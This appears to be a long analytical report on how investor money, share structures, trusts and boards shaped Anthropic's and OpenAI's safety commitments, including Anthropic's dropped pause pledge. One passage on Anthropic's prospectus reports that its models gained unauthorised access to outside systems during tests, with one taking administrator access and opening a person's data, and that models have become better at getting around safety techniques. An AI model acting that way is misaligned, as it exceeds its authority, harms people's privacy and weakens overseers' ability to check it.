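| September to November 2025 | Anthropic reaches a $183bn valuation; Microsoft and Nvidia promise it up to $15bn | Anthropic makes no change |
| February 2026 | Anthropic raises $30bn at $380bn | Anthropic's version 3.0 drops the promise to pause alone |
| March and April 2026 | Google and Amazon agree to conditional investments in Anthropic | Anthropic issues versions 3.1 and 3.2 |
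| May 2026 | Anthropic raises $65bn at $965bn | Anthropic issues version 3.3 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic files confidentially to list its shares | Anthropic proposes a joint, verified pause |
| October and November 2026 | Anthropic publishes its prospectus and lists | Anthropic tells investors that any slowdown must include its rivals |

Anthropic began loosening its safety policy long before the largest investments. In October 2024 it allowed six months instead of three between full assessments of its models, and it removed some fixed rules for running the tests. It said the shorter deadline had forced staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates safety policies, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 because the new version was less specific. But the same revision added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

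In May 2025, just before one of its security standards first applied to a model, Anthropic changed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons threats the standard addressed depended on many people getting unguarded access to a model, so the few employees able to steal one added little risk. The timing looks bad, though Anthropic sold no new shares that month.

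The policy then stayed the same for nine months, while Anthropic's valuation rose to $183bn and two more strategic investors promised it money.

### The old promise and the new one

Anthropic's 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the promise as covering both development and deployment.

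Version 3.0 contains a list of protections that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt, followed by the admission that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into a single year:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
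- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

If a single competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could feasibly copy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

These commitments don't cover a close race against a careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors each expect to finish a highly capable model within three months, and one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to wait in this case, because it has no clear lead and not all its competitors are safe.

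Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, and it admits that it will often lack information about its rivals. A lead can oblige the company to delay, so it has a financial reason to conclude that it doesn't have one. That reason would be stronger if a large payment depended on its revenue.

Anthropic added new duties in return. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review the reports once its models are highly capable. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress. These duties help outsiders notice problems, but the reviewers cannot stop a release. Anthropic writes that the goals should help with work that "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". This is an unusually direct acknowledgement of the conflict that the multitask model describes.

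### Why Anthropic says it changed

Anthropic's main argument is that if one lab paused and the others did not, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also says that the federal government had done little about AI safety, and that the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND describes one security standard that Anthropic discusses as "currently not possible".

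In public comments, Anthropic put more weight on its rivals. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The argument about competition is plausible, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had rivals and still promised to pause. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful lab stops while careless ones continue, has not yet arisen. Since 2023, it had learned that governments were slow and that its tests gave unclear results. But it had responded cautiously to unclear results before, applying stricter safeguards when it could not tell whether a model needed them.

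Anthropic deserves some credit for making the change openly. It had never fully defined its higher safety levels, so it could have formally kept its promise by defining them in a way that was easy to meet. Anthropic says it considered this option but decided that doing so would undermine the policy's purpose.

### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, to allow it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The same update removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI tracks under the framework.

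OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2026 change. OpenAI's requirements apply unless a rival does something dangerous, while Anthropic's strictest recommendations bind it only in particular circumstances. Anthropic also had a similar clause six months before OpenAI did. A footnote in its October 2024 policy let it lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic's old promise was therefore less absolute than many accounts of its removal suggest.

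Relaxing a safeguard would not have helped OpenAI meet SoftBank's condition about its legal form.

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind also warned that it might not adopt its own protocols unless others in the field adopted similar ones. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. Google DeepMind has no outside investor's milestones to meet, so its leaders' agreement is some of the better evidence that competition alone is enough to weaken these promises.

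But Google DeepMind is an imperfect comparison because the labs influence one another. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every lab a reason to loosen its commitments further. If investors pushed one lab to move faster, even rivals with no investors of their own might relax their policies too.

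These frameworks still affect what labs do. In August 2026, OpenAI halted some training for two weeks after a test result that its policy treats as potentially critical.

### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus contains about 70,000 words on risks, compared with about 16,000 in Meta's. Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on building the best frontier models. It also admits that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures.

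Some of the warnings describe things that have already happened. Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Nolan adds that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that the company warns its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result".

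Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to weigh the company's public purpose alongside profit. This duty lets the board accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but does not specify how much lower. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants investors to see a fairly normal business.

He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and investors who bought shares in November could have assumed the same. If Anthropic paused alone, the surprise would probably hurt its share price, which makes pausing alone somewhat harder than it was before the listing.

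Anthropic had set out this position in June. It wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, but warned that a slowdown by one company could backfire if less cautious developers continued, according to The Irish Times (2026). Gizmodo quotes Anthropic as writing "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The systems needed to verify this do not yet exist, and Anthropic noted that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. In 2023, a pause depended on whether Anthropic's own safeguards were ready. Under the June proposal, it would depend on whether rivals also paused and whether new technology could verify that they had. Even then, Anthropic said it expected to pause but did not promise to.

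Buntz (2026) observes in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* that the company proposed the pause just after raising $65bn and filing for a stock market listing. It may have wanted to reassure the public about the listing, or it may equally have believed what it wrote, since proposing a pause that others would have to join did not restrict what it could do.

### The critics' case

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a group of prominent people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

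The center accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics with Holmstrom for research on contracts, also signed.

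The number of signatures is weak evidence that the charges are true, and some signatories have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI and now runs another AI company. But the first two charges are mostly matters of public record, and Anthropic does not deny that it changed its policy.

Critics can make a stronger argument than the statement's, which is that a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing would be expensive. Anthropic kept its promise while doing so cost little, then removed it when its models were, in its own words, close to some of the thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider all labs' safety commitments worthless. If they are right, governments and other labs have less reason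 to trust any voluntary promise, whether from Anthropic or another lab.

Anthropic had also disappointed people before. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, summarises a claim that the company's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. It later released models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, that it described as being at the frontier. This shift began well before the conditional investments of 2026, though an impression is much harder to verify than a published policy.

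Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned before Altman commented on OpenAI's listing, had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), he said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. Amodei responded in a television interview that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) reports that Coxon rejected that description almost at once. So8res is the online name of Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the November statement.

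Soares argues that if a company builds dangerous technology because it expects to do so more safely than others, it takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to force the decision. He does not claim to know whether a company should make that choice.

Anthropic answers the charge about pausing as it did in February. It argues that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful developers, and that it can do more good by staying near the front, publishing its risks and arguing for rules that bind everyone. This defence is strongest if Anthropic's rivals are less careful and its presence makes them more careful. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such documents. The defence is weaker on self-improving AI,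 because a lab that races to build it also gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to the policy for a different reason. She argues that Anthropic always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current products, such as errors and fraud. In her view, the company lost only a "veneer of safety" in February.

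In the statement and most of these critics' accounts, the problem is the company's desire to win, not its investors' contracts. That problem would exist whether or not Google's money depended on a revenue target.

### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

In the same month it dropped the pause, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose. It would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump announced that he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

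Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warns shareholders that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever wins, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

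This is good evidence that Anthropic will accept some commercial risk for a principle. It refused just before it signed its agreement with Google, when it had far less cash than it has now. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* calls the price of refusing "real and continuing" and rejects the idea that the company is simply hypocritical.

The financial cost to Anthropic has probably been modest so far. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200m, less than 1% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But Anthropic could not have known in February how quickly its sales would grow, so its decision was braver than it looks now.

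The refusal also concerned how customers use a model that Anthropic had already built. A company could maintain that kind of refusal and still decline to slow the development of its next model, since slowing down would usually cost it far more. Anthropic's position on military work has also softened. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the labs that once banned military uses and had gradually reversed that position by 2026.

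### Do parent-funded labs keep stronger commitments?

The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 ratings, like its July 2025 grades, did not favour labs with a parent company. Google DeepMind ranked third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and Meta ranked sixth. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also found that even the best companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight.

By July 2026 Meta had risen to fourth, and xAI, which became part of SpaceX early in the year, had fallen from fourth to seventh. The three companies that received failing grades have different sources of funding. DeepSeek grew out of the Chinese hedge fund that funds it, xAI is backed by SpaceX, and the French company Mistral, which came last, relies on outside investors.

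These ratings are a rough guide. Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the method penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt, because their customers add many of the safety controls. The institute's founder, Max Tegmark, also signed the November statement against Anthropic. With so few companies to compare, differences in leadership or country can easily matter more than differences in funding source.

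The ratings are evidence against a simple version of the worry, in which having no outside investors is enough to make a lab careful. They can't show whether Anthropic would have kept its promise to pause if it had needed less money.

### Why the timing proves little

Tech Trenches' critical essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* raises the suspicion that safety commitments weakened as the money grew: "A binding commitment alive at $183 billion was gone by $380 billion." The author concedes that a timeline cannot show anyone's intentions.

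The timing of policy changes can't show much about whether money caused them. Between February and May 2026, Anthropic raised money or agreed to a major investment every month, so any policy change in that period would have come within weeks of a funding event. The company also published its original promise to pause in 2023, less than a week before Amazon announced its first investment. Anyone who thinks the timing in 2026 shows that money weakened the policy would have to explain why money did not weaken it in 2023.

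Better models could have caused both the higher valuations and the weaker commitments. As Claude improved, customers spent more and investors valued Anthropic more highly. The same improvements brought its models closer to the thresholds where the old policy might have required a pause. Both changes could then have happened even if no investor had ever mentioned safety. Stronger competition would have a similar effect, because a lab would need more money and lose more by pausing.

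Anthropic raised its $30bn before it published the new policy, so investors agreed to the $380bn valuation while the old promise was still in force, though they may have known that a change was coming. Google and Anthropic signed their deal in March, so Google's revenue condition could have influenced the February revision only if the two companies were already discussing it, which is possible given how close the dates are.

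Documents inside the company could settle much of this:

- **Drafts and board papers.** Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The drafts would show when the company first decided to drop the pause, and the board papers might show whether directors discussed investors.
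- **Unredacted investment contracts.** These would show whether a pause in training could release Google or Amazon from a payment or put Anthropic in breach.
- **The officer's contract reviews.** The policy requires the officer to review major contracts for consistency with it. A review of the Google agreement could show whether anyone inside the company saw a conflict between revenue targets and safety.
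- **Forecasts given to investors.** If Anthropic promised growth that depended on releasing certain models by certain dates, the old policy would have put those forecasts at risk.

A board paper with no mention of investors would not fully rule out their influence, because directors might not need to write down that shareholders dislike delays. A draft from early 2025 that already removed the pause would be much stronger evidence against that influence, since Anthropic would have made its choice long before the conditional deals of 2026.

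## Voting limits, trusts and boards that are meant to protect a lab's mission

Google and Amazon together own about 28% of Anthropic's outstanding stock, and neither can vote for a director. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the whole board, however much of the company investors buy. These arrangements make it hard for an investor to take over either lab, but they don't remove revenue targets or reduce computing costs. A board with full legal control can also be forced to back down by people it can't replace, as OpenAI's was in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days.

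### What directors owe under Delaware law

Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit with the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. This allows them to make large and lasting sacrifices of profit for the public good, while directors of an ordinary company can in practice make only small or occasional ones.

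The law doesn't tell directors how much weight to give profit. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, point out that a board could give it a third of the weight, or only a fifth, and that Delaware's courts have offered no guidance. A decision stands if the directors were informed, had no personal conflict of interest, and chose something that a person of sound judgement might approve.

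Stockholders can sue to enforce this duty, but members of the public can't. At a listed company, stockholders need to hold only $2m of shares to sue, or 2% of the company if that is less. But the same lenient legal standard protects a board whether it gives up revenue to test a model for longer or cuts the tests to gain revenue.

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt considers this a particular problem at OpenAI. In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (abstract on LexBlog), he argues that Delaware designed the benefit corporation for businesses that wanted to add a mission, whereas OpenAI started with a mission and used the form to make room for profit. As a result, he argues, the law now protects OpenAI's directors when they move away from the mission.

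### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic separates votes from ownership more thoroughly than most companies do.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
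| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's trust makes it unusual, but founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

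The founders' Class F share keeps 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic sells, so raising money doesn't weaken their control. The founders also use it to elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. If they can't reach a majority on how to vote, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so outside shareholders could decide a general vote if the founders disagreed over, say, how fast to grow. The share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days.

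Class F shares have no financial value, but the founders who hold them also own about 240 million Class A shares each, worth about $20bn at the listing price of $83. Each would lose about $240m on paper if the share price fell by one dollar. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This reduces their personal interest in the share price, but it could also make them care about the price for the sake of the causes they support.

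Anthropic's contracts limit Amazon's stake to 12% and Google's to 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps do little to stop an investor that wants to own more. The caps may benefit the investors more, for example by helping them avoid attention from competition regulators. The nonvoting shares protect Anthropic more, because Amazon would still have no general vote even if it waived its cap and held 23.6% of the company.

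Amazon could sell its stake to an unaffiliated buyer, who would get voting shares. Class A holders together have 49.9% of the general vote, so even a buyer of the whole stake would have only part of that.

### The trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to "insulate the Trustees from financial interest" in the company. Anthropic picked the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company.

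According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, later two and then three. Fried and Reiter report that it would get its second seat once Anthropic had raised $5bn, or in May 2026 at the latest, and its third at $6bn, or in May 2027. These were also funding milestones, but they gave a safeguard more power as the company raised more money.

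The board now has seven seats, and the trust fills four of them, but its majority has been fragile. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted one of those four seats as vacant in early October, because Jay Kreps had resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by stockholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break ties.

The trust probably had no board majority in March either, when Anthropic signed its agreement with Google, because the trust's fourth director, Vas Narasimhan, joined only in April. If nobody else joined or left the board in those weeks, the trust's directors outnumbered the others for about a month in the first nine months of 2026.

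Sources also disagree about which directors the trust chose. loops lists Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, as a director elected by common stockholders and infers that the trust picked Chris Liddell. Fried and Reiter, writing in the spring, say that the trust picked Amodei and the common stockholders elected Liddell. The difference matters because a co-founder who helps run the company is a much less independent check on its managers than an outsider.

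*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trustees influence Anthropic by choosing directors and giving advice, but cannot set strategy or run the company from day to day. The directors they choose can vote on whatever comes before the board. Anthropic must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which gives those directors time to object.

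The trustees' backgrounds also affect what they can judge for themselves. The four in office when Anthropic filed its prospectus were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Only Shah remains from the original five, who included the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Such trustees may be very good at spotting a reckless contract or a dishonest manager, but they would depend more on others to judge whether a test for deception in a model was good enough.

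### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's original design let a large enough majority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's advisers called this a failsafe. They did not publish how large the majority had to be, but said the threshold would rise as the company's technology became more powerful.

Critics doubted for this reason that the trust had real power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

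Fried and Reiter call the same provision a "kill switch" and think it makes the arrangement workable. They compare it with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever let independent directors protect the brand's social mission and could not easily remove them. In 2021 those directors announced that they would stop sales in Israeli-controlled territory by not renewing a licence. Boycotts, lawsuits and a large fall in Unilever's share price followed. Unilever then gave the licensee the right to sell there permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried and Reiter argue that trustees who know investors can remove them will avoid going that far.

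They also doubt that investors would remove the trustees during a real threat to humanity, since the threat would endanger investors too and they would fear public anger. This is reasonable if everyone can see the danger. The case is harder when the danger is uncertain. For example, the trustees might think a model needs six more months of testing while investors think it is fine. Investors could then remove the trustees because they sincerely believed the trustees were being unreasonable.

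The stock listing seems to have moved this power. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, voting together, to overrule the trust. Google and Amazon could not take part in such a vote because they hold Class N shares, and this makes the company more independent of its investors. But the founders and employees also hold valuable stock, and they include the managers the trust is supposed to check. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders leave.

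### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's first safeguard was its cap on investors' returns, which it set at 100 times the investment for the first round. An investor who put in $10m could receive up to $1bn, and the nonprofit would get any return above that.

A cap like this affects an investor's incentives only near the limit. Until then, every extra dollar of profit is worth as much to the investor as it would be without a cap, so the investor has the same reason to want fast growth. The cap instead addressed who would own the enormous profits that artificial general intelligence might bring.

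OpenAI also warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and told them that its mission came before profit. The nonprofit's independent directors could not own a stake in the for-profit arm, so on paper the board was unusually free of financial pressure.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he then resigned, though accounts differ on whether he lost his seat before resigning. Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit arm, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

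Microsoft had no power to reverse Altman's dismissal, but it pressed for his return in private, as did the investment firm Thrive Capital and other investors. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission.

The board held out over the weekend and named a new interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. On 20 November, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, also signed.

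The board gave in by 22 November. Altman returned, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left. As a result of the crisis, Microsoft, an investor, gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

Besides its job offer, Microsoft had power over OpenAI because it supplied the company's computing and was still paying its $10bn investment in instalments. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft threatened to withhold any of that money. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since they owned equity and expected a chance to sell some of it at a valuation of about $86bn.

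### Too much power or too little?

Fried and Reiter think the crisis shows what can happen when directors are accountable to nobody. The board endangered the investors' money, and if it acted to protect safety, it damaged that cause too. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it". Altman kept his job, and the directors and researchers most concerned about safety left.

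*Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence* draws nearly the opposite lesson, that the board had too little power. It emphasises that Altman owed his reinstatement to Microsoft, both an investor and a supplier, and to a workforce OpenAI couldn't replace. On this reading, OpenAI may also have drifted far from its original commitments before the crisis.

The dispute may also have had little to do with safety. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that people still disagree about its causes three years later, and that an independent review found a breakdown in trust. According to OpenAI's summary of that review, the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have had other motives, but argue that the result was harmful either way.

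The claim that the board made OpenAI less safe is plausible but hard to establish. Some of the people who left went many months after the crisis, and might have left anyway. But most of Kahn's sources said that the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power got worse after the crisis.

OpenAI's investors had no votes and its independent directors had no financial stake, but the board still lost the dispute over its dismissal of the chief executive because staff could leave and a strategic investor was ready to hire them. Voting rules cannot prevent staff from leaving or an investor from hiring them. But dismissing a popular chief executive is an extreme step, and the board gave its staff very little explanation. A board that delayed one model by two months and published its reasons would give employees much less reason to leave.

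Under Anthropic's rules, a similar revolt could become a formal vote. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the founders and employees could try to overrule the trust without anyone having to leave. This might save the company from collapse, but it would also make it easier for staff to defeat the board.

### OpenAI after October 2025

OpenAI's nonprofit kept control when the company restructured to meet its investors' conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the public benefit corporation.

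The attorneys general of Delaware and California set out conditions under which they would not object to the restructuring:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not weigh stockholders' financial interests at all.
- A majority of the directors must be independent of the company's management.
- The Foundation must keep its Safety and Security Committee, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
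- The committee can order safety measures, including halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit.

The Foundation can also block certain major transactions and changes to the company's public benefit. Other stockholders have one countervailing power, which is to remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree. But the Foundation can choose the replacements, so investors would gain little.

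OpenAI's rules protect safety more firmly than Anthropic's. They require directors to put safety ahead of profit, which Anthropic's rules only allow. Anthropic's trust also has no committee that can stop a release.

The people applying OpenAI's rules may be less independent, however. Nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, so in most cases they supervise themselves. Fried says Altman selected the current board, and doubts that its members will do "anything crazy" soon. Fried and Reiter add that a pause at OpenAI would achieve less than it would have in 2023, because rivals have caught up.

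The Foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI. It received 26% of the company, worth about $130bn at the time, and a warrant for more shares if OpenAI's valuation reaches a certain milestone. The warrant gives the body meant to resist commercial pressure a performance condition of its own. The Foundation's directors don't personally receive the money, but they decide which charitable causes get it. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, has no financial stake in the company.

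The attorneys general can intervene if the Foundation neglects the mission, but they may lack the staff or political support to do so. Fried also says that if OpenAI's structure makes a stock listing difficult, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the conditions.

### The same safeguards against four kinds of pressure

Investors can influence a lab through votes, payment conditions, the lab's dependence on a supplier, and its need for another funding round. Each safeguard stops some of these kinds of influence much better than others.

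| Safeguard | Votes and board seats | Payment conditions | Dependence on suppliers | Need for new money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Class N shares | Keep Google and Amazon out of general votes | No effect | No effect | Let partners invest without gaining votes |
| Ownership caps | Little effect, since Class N has no general vote | No effect | No effect | May push an investor's money into notes instead of shares |
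| Founders' Class F share | Outvotes all other stockholders on general matters | Founders can tolerate a missed target | No effect | New shares can't dilute it |
| Anthropic's trust | Elects most directors | Its directors can tolerate a missed target | Its directors can oppose new contracts | Trustees have no shares to protect |
| OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee | The Foundation appoints every director | Directors must ignore profit on safety questions | The committee can halt a release, but the bills continue | The Foundation gains from a higher valuation |
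| OpenAI's former profit cap | No effect | No effect | No effect | Discouraged investors, who wanted it removed |

An investor can have considerable influence without votes, as Google does at Anthropic. Part of the funding Google has promised depends on Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic has to buy computing from Google until 2033. These terms come from contracts, so they would be the same if Google owned no shares.

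A board has the most control over such contracts before the company signs them, when directors can ask what a revenue target would reward or refuse a purchase commitment that doesn't allow for a long delay. Once signed, a contract still binds the company after its directors change. For example, Anthropic's contract with Amazon lasts ten years, while its trustees serve one-year terms.

Boards may also never see much of the commercial pressure on a lab. Goldblatt argues that OpenAI's structure misses "sustained commercial pressure that never triggers a formal checkpoint". For example, the Superalignment team's shortage of chips came from quarterly budgets and refused requests, so a committee that reviews releases would have had no obvious moment to object.

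### Choosing to miss a milestone

Defenders of these safeguards reasonably argue that a lab doesn't have to meet a payment condition, and that directors who don't need investors' votes can decide to give up the tranche for a safer model.

Suppose Anthropic's directors delay a model's release by two months and the company misses Google's revenue target. Google couldn't campaign to replace the directors, because it holds Class N shares rather than ordinary voting shares. The founders and the trust together elect the whole board. Delaware law would probably protect the directors if they had studied the decision and had no conflict of interest. At OpenAI, directors who found a serious safety problem would not be allowed to consider the lost revenue.

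This freedom is most useful when the lab is rich, because its board could easily accept the small extra cost of raising the money elsewhere. An independent board at a cash-poor lab could still choose to bear a much larger loss, but its independence would not supply the missing money. If the lab might run out of cash, even directors who cared only about safety might decide that it had to keep growing to survive.

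Directors also have to want to use their freedom. Goldblatt compares how the two labs responded to the US military in February 2026. Anthropic resisted the government's demands, which he attributes to its leader's conviction, while OpenAI did not visibly resist, even though its safeguards were more elaborate. Anthropic's founders did not yet have their Class F share, so Amodei took the risk of resisting without the voting control he and his colleagues have now. The confrontation suggests that a board's legal powers are a poor guide to how it will act, although one case can't show that structure is unimportant.

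The defenders' reply is much weaker for purchase commitments. If Anthropic misses a revenue target, it loses only the chance to sell Google some shares, but if it misses a payment for computing, it breaks a contract, and its suppliers can demand the money whatever the directors think about safety. Directors can prepare by keeping a large cash reserve or committing to less capacity, but once the contracts are in force, they can delay a model only as long as the company can pay its bills.

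## What regulators and contract terms could do

Directors can refuse a contract that rewards haste, but they can't easily get out of one after signing it. Governments could limit what these contracts contain, or require safety work regardless of what the contracts reward. So far, competition regulators have studied investors' stakes in AI labs but haven't publicly challenged a payment condition. New safety laws mostly hold a lab to a framework it writes itself. Investors and labs could also add safety terms to their contracts, but no publicly known contract includes any.

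### Competition inquiries

According to the FTC staff report of January 2025, at least one partnership barred the lab from releasing a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud, and from offering its direct customers a substantially better model than the one available there. Such a parity clause could slow a release, because both services must be ready, but it could also prevent a lab from trying out a model cautiously on its own customers first.

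At least one investor also received advance notice of important decisions. The staff did not assess whether any of these terms were legal. The companies' evidence ended in September 2024, about a year and a half before the conditional deals of 2026. Ferguson backed only part of the report (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025) and became the agency's chairman days later.

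The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide whether three investments counted as mergers. The lowest level of control that counts is "material influence" over a company's policy, which an investor can have without a majority of votes.

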